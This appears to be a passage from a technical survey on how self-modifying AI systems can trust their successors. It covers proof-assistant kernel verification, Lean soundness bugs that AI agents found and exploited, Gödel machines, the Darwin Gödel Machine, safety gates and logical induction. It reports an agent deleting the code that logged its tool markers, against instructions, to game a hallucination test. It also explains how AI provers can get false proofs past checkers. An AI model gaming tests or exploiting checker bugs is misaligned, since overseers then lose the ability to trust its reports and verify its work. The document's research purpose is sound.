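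Defenders answer that any definition of trust under which sensible agents do not trust themselves must be a bad one. They ask the parent to trust only the successor's proofs, and they treat whether the successor will act on those proofs as a separate question. Critics consider that question central, because delegating a task means letting someone else act. One critic later conceded that it was a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle to arise. That concession about the word is fair, but a new definition doesn't give the parent the proof that its original rule requires.

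A designer can instead let the successor take any action for which the fixed checker has accepted a proof in T. The parent then doesn't need to prove anything about the successor's future reasoning. The designer has decided to trust T on the parent's behalf, and the successor can act only as fast as it can produce proofs.

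## Proof assistants that verify their own kernels

If a fixed checker must accept a proof before a successor can take any action, a bug in the checker can make this safeguard fail. Since 2006, researchers have tried to prevent this by proving checkers correct, often in the same proof assistant (a program such as Lean or Isabelle) that the checker belongs to. These proofs are the closest existing software comes to a system certifying its equal. But any such proof that covers the logic's consistency either uses a stronger logic or relies on an assumption that the logic being certified cannot prove.

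### What a kernel does and how it fails

HOL Light is a small proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which allows general statements about functions and properties as well as about individual things. Much of the program helps users find proofs. Errors in those parts cannot produce a false theorem, because only the kernel, which has about 400 lines of code, can create theorems. John Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), compares it to the kernel of an operating system, the only part that runs with full privileges. Hales, in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), says he is one of many people who have scrutinised the code.

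Kernels have had bugs. At least once, someone announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, but the result came from a bug in the prover. Harrison describes two kinds of error in earlier HOL systems. One is a programming mistake, and almost all the mistakes of this kind that he knew of in HOL provers involved renaming variables. For example, "for every y there is an x greater than y" is true of numbers, but a program that substitutes x for y without first renaming the existing x gets "there is an x greater than x", which is false.

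The other kind is a mistake in the rules. Early versions of HOL let a definition depend on a type that did not appear in the type of the constant being defined. Someone could define c as the statement "type A has exactly one member" and then apply the definition to a type with one member and to a type with two. Since c is true for the first type and false for the second, the system proves a contradiction, even if the program follows its rules correctly.

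### Harrison's two proofs

Harrison wanted to use HOL Light to show that its rules are consistent and that its kernel follows them. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of the first claim in HOL Light's own logic, if that logic is consistent. He therefore proved two similar results:

- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one added axiom, called I, proves that full HOL is consistent.

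The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, the consistency proof needs only a tiny model:

1. Suppose there is one individual and there are two truth values.
2. Every other type consists of functions between types already built, so it is finite. For example, there are four functions from truth values to truth values.
3. All these finite types fit inside one infinite set, such as the natural numbers. Full HOL has such a set, so it can define what it means for a statement of the weaker logic to be true in the model.
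4. The axioms are true in the model and the rules preserve truth. A contradiction is false in the model, so the weaker logic does not prove one.

With the axiom of infinity, the types are no longer finite. There are more sets of individuals than individuals, more sets of those sets, and so on without end. HOL can prove that each level exists, but not that any single set is large enough to hold them all. Axiom I provides such a set by asserting that some type is larger than the type of individuals, and that whenever a set is smaller than this type, so is the set of all its subsets. Harrison sees nothing dubious in the axiom because standard set theory proves that such a set exists.

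Neither result shows HOL certifying itself. The first is still useful in practice, because a renaming bug leads to a contradiction whether or not the logic has an axiom of infinity. But the HOL description of the kernel that Harrison verified differs from the real code in some details. It also leaves out the rules for defining new constants and types, where the error about type A had occurred.

The argument is also circular, since a bug in HOL Light might have let a false correctness theorem through. Harrison replies that it would be a strange coincidence if a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere affected this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs for checking in Isabelle/HOL, which is organised so differently that it probably does not share the same bugs. Hales reports that other researchers later translated the proof into two more systems and rechecked it there.

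### Down to the machine code

HOL Light runs on top of OCaml, a general-purpose programming language, and Hales points out two OCaml features that could undermine a correct kernel. One bypasses the type system that prevents code outside the kernel from creating theorems. The other lets a program change a piece of text after creating it, so someone could edit a theorem to state something the kernel never proved.

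Ramana Kumar and colleagues closed these gaps by writing a HOL kernel in CakeML, a language with a precise mathematical definition and a verified compiler. They also made the soundness proof cover definitions of new types and constants. *Candle* (2025) extends the result to a complete copy of HOL Light. Its main theorem is that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic.

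This line of work uses a soundness theorem of the form "if there is a universe of sets with these properties, then everything the system proves is valid", instead of adding Harrison's axiom I. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020), in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, use the same method to prove the consistency of a version of HOL that, like Isabelle, allows one constant to have different definitions for different types. They call the assumption an "asterisk" on self-verification. Stating it in the theorem shows which results depend on it and keeps it out of other proofs in the same system, but does not make it weaker.

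They started from a published pen-and-paper consistency proof by Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu, and machine checking revealed two mistakes in how it handled variable names and substitution, both of which they could fix. No such proof covers the physical computer, though. Hales mentions that stray particles flip bits in memory, more often at high altitude.

### Where the stronger logic becomes necessary

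In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) ask what a logic can certify about a copy of itself. They describe the core of HOL as a mathematical object inside Isabelle/HOL and, like Harrison, get different answers with and without the axiom of infinity.

If the copy has no axiom of infinity, plain Isabelle/HOL proves it consistent, using a model with a single individual. Gödel's second theorem does not apply, because the copy contains no arithmetic. Isabelle/HOL itself has an axiom of infinity, so the certifying logic is again stronger than the one it certifies. A copy without the axiom is enough for some purposes, including LogiKEy, a method for representing ethical and legal theories in HOL.

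Benzmüller and Kirchner show that requiring the copy to have infinitely many individuals causes the difficulty only if the requirement is stated in certain ways. It can be stated as an endless list of statements, "there are at least two individuals", "there are at least three", and so on. Plain Isabelle/HOL can prove that the copy remains consistent with all of them added, because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these statements, and a large enough finite model makes all of those true.

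The usual axiom of infinity is a single statement that no finite model satisfies. Under this axiom, some function gives different results for different individuals but never gives one particular individual as its result. Adding one to a natural number is such a function, because it never gives 0. The axiom implies every statement in the list but does not follow from them. Benzmüller and Kirchner's proof yields a model that has infinitely many individuals but no such function.

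With this axiom and an axiom of choice, the copy can reproduce the core of Isabelle/HOL. If plain Isabelle/HOL proved the copy consistent, it would prove its own core consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Benzmüller and Kirchner give this argument on paper and have not formalised it. They prove the copy consistent by adding a set-theoretic universe. Their proof uses only seven assumptions about this universe, and the model needs only sets reachable from the natural numbers by taking power sets finitely many times, whereas ordinary set theory contains far larger sets.

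The universe is used only to prove that the copy with the axiom of infinity is consistent. Given that consistency, plain Isabelle/HOL can construct a model of the copy. Anthropic's Claude drafted proof scripts, Benzmüller and Kirchner revised them, and Isabelle's kernel checked every proof. The theorems cover the core logic, but not the program that runs it or Isabelle's full system of definitions.

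### Correct programs and consistent rules

Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle and published the first machine-checked proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*. He thinks people read too much into Gödel's theorems. In *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, Paulson (2021) argues that they are no obstacle to formalised mathematics, because mathematicians can add a stronger axiom to the proof assistant if a proof needs one.

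A similar argument applies to kernels. Proving that a program implements its rules correctly means comparing the program with the rules, which doesn't require the rules to be consistent. PA can prove that a particular program accepts exactly the valid proofs in PA. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, and such a proof would catch the renaming bugs.

Milawa, a proof assistant by Jared Davis, can replace its own checker. It starts with a simple checker, which is easy to trust but needs very long proofs. A user can install a more powerful checker after proving that it accepts only statements that were already provable with the original. This proof does not have to show that those statements are true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent the replacement. Milawa can go through a series of such replacements, each able to check much shorter proofs than the last. The set of provable statements stays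 the same, so the successors are faster in practice but equal in logical strength. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved Milawa sound in another system, HOL4, whose logic is stronger.

Verifying the kernel is harder to separate from proving the logic consistent in Coq, a proof assistant with a richer language of types. Coq's kernel often has to check whether two expressions mean the same thing, which it does by computing both. If such a computation could run forever, the kernel might never give an answer. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used Coq to verify a checker for a large part of Coq, assuming that these computations always end. This assumption, called normalisation, implies that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Coq therefore cannot prove normalisation for its full logic if that logic is consistent. This is an obstacle even to proving that the checker always finishes.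 A checker that gave up after a fixed number of steps would avoid the problem, but it might reject some valid proofs.

Lean has a similar project, Lean4Lean, in which Mario Carneiro rewrote the kernel in Lean, aiming to verify it there. Benzmüller and Kirchner note that parts of the underlying theory are still unsettled. Carneiro had earlier proved Lean's logic consistent on paper, assuming standard set theory with infinitely many very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. Lean arranges its types in levels, and each level provides a model of the theory with one fewer level. This resembles the descending chain T+3, T+2, T+1.

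Proving that a program implements its rules correctly does not show that the rules are sound. The early HOL rule that allowed the definition involving type A would have passed this check, because the program implemented it correctly. A perfect checker for "PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent" would accept false statements as theorems. Knowing that accepted statements are true also requires a reason to believe the axioms.

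### Kernel bugs in 2026

In a mailing-list discussion with Matthias Schmalz and others, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a bug of this kind spoil anyone's work, but had seen wrong axioms, unrealistic models and proofs of irrelevant properties spoil a great deal of it. That fits well with what happens when people make honest mistakes, but the bugs found in Lean in 2026 show what can happen when a person or an AI system looks for proofs that a kernel should reject.

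Patrick Hulin discovered a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026). The bug let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

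The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if we start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. The disproof exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain type definitions. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that they had a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. According to Lean's release notes, the bug could also be exploited against comparator. Nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar had built his proof to exploit both. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson declined to gloat because Isabelle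 has had soundness bugs too.

Lean's August release fixed several more bugs. In one case, the kernel kept a record of which expressions it had found to be equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal too. That conclusion was correct, but the kernel's direct test could fail to match a with c, so its answer depended on the order of earlier comparisons. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug after the company's internal models found it, and an OpenAI agent then used it to write two proofs of a contradiction. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another bug, which the Lean developers believe Lean4Lean does not have.

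Another bug in Lean involved the counter that records how many times a program refers to an object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, someone could make the counter overflow and use the resulting memory error to prove a contradiction. A proof that Lean's rules are consistent would not have prevented this. Candle's theorem covers the machine code, so it is meant to exclude such errors in Candle.

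Some risks lie outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a mismatch between the definition of a text-handling function in Lean and its compiled version. When the function is used to get one character at an extremely distant position in a text, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results proved a contradiction and, from it, Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean displayed the proof as correct, but the proof's list of axioms showed that it also relied on compiled code, so a careful user could have noticed.

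None of these bugs came from an inconsistency in Lean's intended axioms. So far, the practical risk in a checker has come mostly from the program and the software around it, as Paulson's view would lead us to expect. But the bugs weaken Harrison's reply about coincidence, because an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug that is unlikely to affect an honest proof by chance. A successor behind a fixed checker could exploit such a bug by submitting a proof, without tampering with the checker.

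The Lean project maintains a site where anyone can submit an independent kernel, in the hope that disagreements between kernels will expose bugs. This should make cheating harder, although Kumar's proof got past two checkers by exploiting a separate bug in each.

### A prover that can act on provability

A verified kernel still has to see each proof. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar tried to give HOL4 the step that Löb's theorem denies to PA, from "φ is provable" to φ. Their method has four parts:

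1. Assume that there is a sufficiently large universe of sets.
2. Use it to build a model of HOL inside HOL4.
3. Apply the soundness theorem, which shows that every provable statement is true in the model.
4. For the particular statement φ, prove that φ has the same meaning in the model as it has outside. If φ is provable, it follows that φ is true.

The fourth part needs a separate proof for each statement, because HOL cannot define truth for all its own statements at once. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a tool that automates these proofs. With it, a parent that reasons in HOL plus the large universe can rely on a successor's future theorems in ordinary HOL without seeing their proofs.

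The successor is again weaker than its parent. To let a successor keep its parent's strength, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an endless series of ever larger universes and leave unspecified how many of them an agent may rely on, much as Fallenstein's earlier theory left its number κ unspecified. They call this approach "model polymorphism" and intended it for verifying systems that replace themselves. The result shows that a working proof assistant can carry out this kind of reasoning, but the parent has to assume that more sets exist than HOL can prove to exist.

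### What the certificate is worth to a doubter

Harrison's second proof assumes more than HOL does, so it does not reassure someone who doubts that HOL is consistent. It is more useful to someone who trusts the axioms but doubts the program.

A mathematician who works in ZFC already accepts much larger sets than those in Benzmüller and Kirchner's model, so that person can accept the stronger theory without assuming anything new. Someone who accepts only HOL has to decide whether to accept the extra assumption.

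Philosophers disagree about whether someone who accepts HOL can decline to accept that it is sound. Solomon Feferman held that accepting a theory commits us to more than its theorems, including the claim that those theorems are true. Paulson similarly says that we would not use a system if we didn't believe it was consistent. If Feferman is right, someone who accepts HOL is already committed to its soundness, and adding soundness as an axiom only makes that commitment explicit.

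Walter Dean, in *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015), objects that some people have good reasons to accept a theory and go no further. William Tait, for example, argued that primitive recursive arithmetic captures exactly the reasoning that does not presuppose infinite collections. Suppose a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. Given these two conditions, primitive recursive arithmetic can show that the property holds for any particular number by stepping up from 0. If we add the principle that whatever the theory proves about each number is true, the property holds for every number. The principle therefore yields the induction axiom of Peano arithmetic, which goes beyond what Tait's argument supports. So someone who accepts primitive recursive arithmetic for Tait's reason can consistently decline to add this principle.

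Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza propose a middle position in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (2019). They argue that anyone who accepts a theory must accept that its axioms are true, but whether they must also accept that all its theorems are true depends on why they accepted the theory. The step from true axioms to true theorems is larger than it looks because it requires induction over proofs of every length, using the notion of truth itself.

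This middle position seems the most plausible for people. A mathematician who accepts PA because its axioms describe the natural numbers has good reason to think its theorems are true, while Tait's finitist does not. An AI system that may act only on proofs in T cannot use such reasons unless its designer has written them into its rules.

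## The Gödel machine and later systems that test instead of prove

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical AI system that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that finds and checks proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. By 2025, researchers had built programs that rewrite themselves in a similar way but accept changes based on tests instead of proofs.

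### Axioms and proof search

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment, using any ordinary method of learning from rewards, and need not be very good at it. The other, the proof searcher, looks for ways to improve the whole system. It reasons from axioms about:

- the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory
- costs and rewards, such as a penalty when the machine's robot bumps into an obstacle
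- the environment, which may be no more than a range of probabilities for what the machine will observe
- the machine's own initial code
- its utility, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life
- arithmetic and probability theory.

The Gödel machine can hold a complete description of its own code without an infinite regress, because a program can print its own source code.

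The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the contents of the machine's memory at a given time, so they cannot write an invalid proof. Because the memory includes inputs from the environment, the machine can also reason from experience.

Shorter programs get more of the search time. If some program w would find a proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a fixed multiple of f/P(w) steps, where P(w) is the probability that the searcher assigns to w in advance. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can be enormous, about 10^15 if w consists of 50 instructions and there are two possible instructions. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can also rewrite the searcher if it can prove that this would help.

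### The target theorem

Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove a target theorem:

*The utility of switching to the new code now is higher than the utility of continuing to run the present code.*

Continuing to search includes making any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. If a small speed-up today would prevent a much larger one tomorrow, switching today would be worse than continuing, so the target theorem would be false.

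This is the basis of Schmidhuber's theorem that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" if its axioms are consistent. The phrase overstates the result, because the new code is optimal only relative to what the current searcher would go on to find, not among all possible programs. Consistency is also too weak an assumption, as it was for Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's self-rewriting program, because consistent axioms about the environment can still be wrong.

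Schmidhuber concedes that Gödel's theorems limit the machine. Even with unlimited computing power, it never makes a useful rewrite whose benefit its axioms cannot prove. With limited power, it also misses useful rewrites whose proofs it cannot find in time. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people could do little better when no such proof exists. But engineers often adopt changes that they have tested but cannot prove useful. A Gödel machine could do something similar, since it only has to prove that a rewrite is better on average. Its designer would have to supply axioms that connect test results with future rewards.

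### Trust in the searcher's future proofs

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle applies to Gödel machines. They describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose default action is to keep running the same agent.

One of Schmidhuber's examples shows the difficulty. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them makes things better. If the machine's theory were unsound, a faster searcher could lead it to harmful rewrites sooner. To prove that the speed-up is useful, the machine would have to rely on proofs in its own theory that it has not yet found.

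Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Gödel machine also has difficulty when the new code does not use proofs, because it must still prove that the new code is better than continuing with the present code. If the machine's theory is inconsistent, the present code could prove anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible program. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the new code is better. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, which requires the new code only to be at least as good. This doesn't help much, since good code can still be worse than the best possible program.

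They conclude that the machine cannot prove any act strictly better than its default. This seems too strong, because the objection doesn't apply to another of Schmidhuber's examples. Suppose the machine's initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, while repeatedly pressing a lever would earn the maximum reward. Any delay loses reward, whatever the machine does afterwards, so it can prove that it should start pressing now, even if continuing the initial program would eventually lead to the best possible program. The machine can approve a rewrite if it can put an upper bound on the reward from continuing without relying on its future proofs, but it probably can't do this for most interesting improvements.

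A machine with a known, finite lifetime can find only proofs up to some length, so in principle it could rely on the kind of certificate Friedman and Pudlák studied. However, the certificate may be too long to be useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement of proof because they think most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained.

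The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few working children have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
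3. The DGM tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

A new agent can therefore join even if it scores worse than its parent. This was useful because two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents. A Gödel machine would have to prove in advance that accepting a worse version would lead to better results later.

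After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The results are from 2025 and used models that are now well out of date, so they are useful mainly for comparing the DGM with its own starting point. Two simpler versions did worse than the full DGM, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one with no archive.

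The tests give real but limited evidence of improvement. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full set. A drop like this is common when a search picks the highest scorer on a small test. However, the agent developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's score, so it had not just adapted to one benchmark. It also outperformed the original agent when Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with either of two others.

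The successors here are equal to their parents in an important respect, because the language model stays the same and only the program around it changes. The DGM also cannot alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents in the archive. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because the DGM does not require a proof that its successors reason soundly. However, it relies on the assumption that agents that score well on coding tasks are also good at improving themselves.

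High scores can also come from gaming the test. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce hallucination, in which a model claims to have used a tool that it never ran. They detected this with special markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. One agent removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The DGM ran inside an isolated environment with time limits, which limited the damage agents could do but didn't stop them from gaming the test.

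### Other rules for accepting a change

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which Schmidhuber co-authored, scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. This scoring is closer to the original target theorem, which also accounts for later rewrites. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's creators proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew these scores exactly could simulate a Gödel machine. But an agent's exact score depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so in practice the system can only estimate it.

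SICA, another self-improving coding agent from 2025, has a simpler rule: the agent with the best test results makes the next change. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, rather than waiting for a separate round of testing.

*Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the DGM's archive but also lets an agent rewrite the procedure that generates new modifications. This restores some of the original Gödel machine's self-reference, but without a proof that a change to the procedure will make later changes better.

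### Safety tests over unlimited rewrites

A designer could add a safety test to a system like the DGM. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a test, or gate, can remain reliable over an unlimited number of changes. Let δₙ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts at step n, and bₙ the share of safe changes that it accepts. Scrivens requires two things:

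- **Finite total risk.** The sum of all the δₙ is finite. If no δₙ is 1, there is then some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change.
- **Unbounded total benefit.** The sum of all the bₙ is infinite, so the gate does not effectively stop accepting safe changes.

The main theorem is about classifiers that label a change safe or unsafe based on some of its features. Scrivens proves that no classifier can meet both conditions if δₙ falls at least as fast as c/n^p, for some constants c > 0 and p > 1. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any set of feature values with positive probability among safe changes also has positive probability among unsafe ones. It also assumes that unsafe changes are not too rare, compared with safe ones, anywhere in the overlap, and that both distributions stay the same over time.

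The proof is short:

1. Because of the overlap, a gate that accepts safe changes must also accept some unsafe ones. A standard inequality gives bₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, where C and β are constants and β is less than 1.
2. Suppose δₙ is 1/n² and β is 2/3. Then bₙ is at most C/n^(4/3).
3. Adding up 1/n^(4/3) over all n gives about 3.6, so the total benefit is at most 3.6C.

For other values of p, the argument works if β is greater than 1/p, and the overlap assumption guarantees that such a β exists.

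However, a classifier gate can meet both conditions if its risk falls more slowly. Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem does not cover δₙ = 1/(n(log n)²), which still has a finite sum. If the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width, the best classifier with this δₙ has unbounded total benefit, because bₙ/δₙ grows faster than any power of log n.

A second theorem covers any finite number of steps and is probably more useful in practice. Suppose the bell curves are one standard deviation apart and the δₙ may add up to no more than 1 over a million steps. Even the best classifier can then accept only about 87 out of a million safe changes. But adding up the δₙ treats every proposed change as if it were unsafe. If unsafe proposals are rare, the actual risk is much lower, and the gate can be less strict.

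### A verifier for small changes

Scrivens's solution is to replace the classifier with a verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Suppose a robot's controller has kept it at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of test scenarios, and that changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L·d. Any controller whose parameters are within m/L of the original's is then safe in the same scenarios, so the verifier only has to measure the distance between the two sets of parameters.

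This verifier meets both conditions because it accepts some safe changes and no unsafe ones. But it is also a rule that labels changes as safe or unsafe. The theorem does not apply to it because every change inside this "ball" of parameters is safe, which violates the overlap assumption. A classifier that sees all the parameters could in principle learn the same rule. Meeting both conditions therefore depends on whether the gate has enough information to identify a region with no unsafe changes, not on whether we call it a classifier or a verifier.

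The benefit can also be unbounded even if the system doesn't get much better. The sum counts accepted changes, whatever their size, and a system confined to one ball can make small changes forever without moving more than m/L from where it started. To go further, it has to find a safe controller near the ball's edge, test it again and draw a new ball around it.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tried both approaches on a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. All 18 classifiers failed. One, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. Five standard classifiers kept accepting unsafe changes at a roughly constant rate, which makes the total risk infinite. Scrivens had not made these five stricter over time, so their failure is little evidence about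 the theorem.

The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes, and all were safe. But these changes were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers, and a gate that accepted everything would have got the same result. In another test, with changes of the larger size, the verifier accepted none.

A chain of ten balls improved the controller's performance by about 10%, but in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050. In a similar experiment with a robot arm and obstacles, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes. The proof rules out accepting unsafe changes if L is correct, but Scrivens estimated L from a sample of changes and added a safety factor. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculated L mathematically. This makes the guarantee much stronger, but at the largest size it shrinks the ball's radius by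 a factor of more than 700.

Scrivens also tried the method while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model counted as "safe" if it passed a test of ten adversarial prompts. The distance check alone approved 158 of 200 training steps, and the model passed the full test at the other 42. When the test had 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full tests and did not pass at the end of the run. Even if the estimate of L were right, the certificate would cover only the prompts in the test. The method also requires comparing the parameters of the parent and successor directly, so it could not certify a successor with a different architecture.

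## Agents that trust successors by probability and track record

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Scrivens's gates accept or reject changes by rules that their designers fixed in advance. An agent that reasons with probabilities can instead decide for itself, by judging whether building the successor has a better expected outcome than the alternatives. It may approve a successor that it expects to make some mistakes.

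Löb's theorem does not carry over directly to such agents, because its proof relies on condition P2, which does not hold for beliefs short of certainty. If T proves φ and φ → ψ, it also proves ψ. But an agent that is 99% sure of φ and 99% sure of φ → ψ may be only 98% sure of ψ, so P2 fails if we read □ as "the agent is at least 99% sure".

Self-referential sentences can still cause problems for agents that reason with probabilities. In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein warned that arguments like Löb's also apply to naive kinds of probabilistic reasoning, so the difficulty was unlikely to disappear by itself.

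### What an agent can know about its own probabilities

To trust a successor built like itself, an agent needs accurate beliefs about how such agents form beliefs. Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to a sentence φ. It seems natural to require that if P(φ) is 0.7, the agent is certain that P(φ) is 0.7. Now let G be the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 1".

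1. Suppose P(G) is below 1. Then the agent is certain that it is below 1. That is what G says, so the agent is certain of G, and P(G) is 1 after all.
2. Suppose P(G) is 1. Then the agent is certain that it is 1. That makes G false, so P(G) is 0.

Both cases end in a contradiction. This is a relative of the liar paradox, which comes from the sentence "this sentence is false". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided it with a weaker requirement, the reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

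*If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.*

The agent can now know its own probabilities to any precision, but never exactly. The first step of the paradox still works with a = −1 and b = 1, so P(G) is 1. The second step fails because every open interval that contains 1 also contains numbers slightly below 1. The agent is certain that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but it need not be certain that P(G) equals 1. If the principle used closed intervals, which include their endpoints, we could choose the interval from 1 to 1 and the paradox would return.

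MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The four researchers used a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable probabilities exist, but the proof does not show how to compute them, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

The agent is also certain of something false. P(G) is 1, so G is false, but the agent is sure that P(G) is less than 1, by an amount smaller than any ordinary fraction. This resembles the contradiction in ZF that Herreshoff's theories place at a number nobody can count to.

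A second limit resembles Gödel's. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that an agent that satisfies the reflection principle must assign probability 0 to its own beliefs being coherent and satisfying such a principle. The agent is certain that P(G) is below 1, but if it supposes that its beliefs are coherent and satisfy the principle, it can repeat step 1 and conclude that P(G) is 1. It therefore has to rule out the supposition, even though the supposition is true. Such an agent could hardly approve a copy of itself on the grounds that the copy's beliefs about itself are accurate.

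### The self-trust theorem of logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. We can picture these probabilities as market prices. On each day n, the inductor's probability for a statement φ is its price for a share that pays $1 if φ is true. The only condition is that no trader who follows an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

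The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise offer an agent bets that are certain to lose it money. Demski and colleagues point out that this assumes the bookmaker knows every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs. Under logical induction, the agent only has to be hard to exploit.

This condition leads to a kind of self-trust. If the inductor kept giving sentences low prices that it would predictably raise a month later, a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. So in the long run, today's prices must take account of the inductor's expected later prices.

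Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are sentences that a program can write out efficiently, and p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are probabilities that can be worked out from the market's prices. Let Qₙ be the probability that the inductor will give φₙ on some later day f(n). The self-trust theorem states:

*Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Qₙ > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Qₙ > pₙ)]*

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind(Qₙ > pₙ) is 0 if Qₙ is at most pₙ, and increases steadily to 1 as Qₙ rises slightly above pₙ. The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least the right side, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

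In words, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φₙ a probability above pₙ, it should already give φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ. Say φₙ is "plan n is safe" and pₙ is 0.95. If the inductor thinks there is an even chance that it will later be clearly more than 95% sure, it must now give a probability of at least about 0.475 to "I will be that sure, and the plan is safe". The gradual climb in Ind serves the same purpose as the open intervals in the reflection principle, since a sharp cut-off would bring back the problem with sentences like G.

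The theorem is much less useful for a decision made today. It describes what happens as n grows without limit, so the inductor may violate the inequality badly on any finite number of days, and the theorem gives no way to calculate when the violations end. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice.

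The theorem is also about one inductor's later beliefs. A separate successor with its own market of beliefs is just another source of information, and the parent would have to learn from experience how reliable the successor is.

### Taking the existence of an argument as a reason

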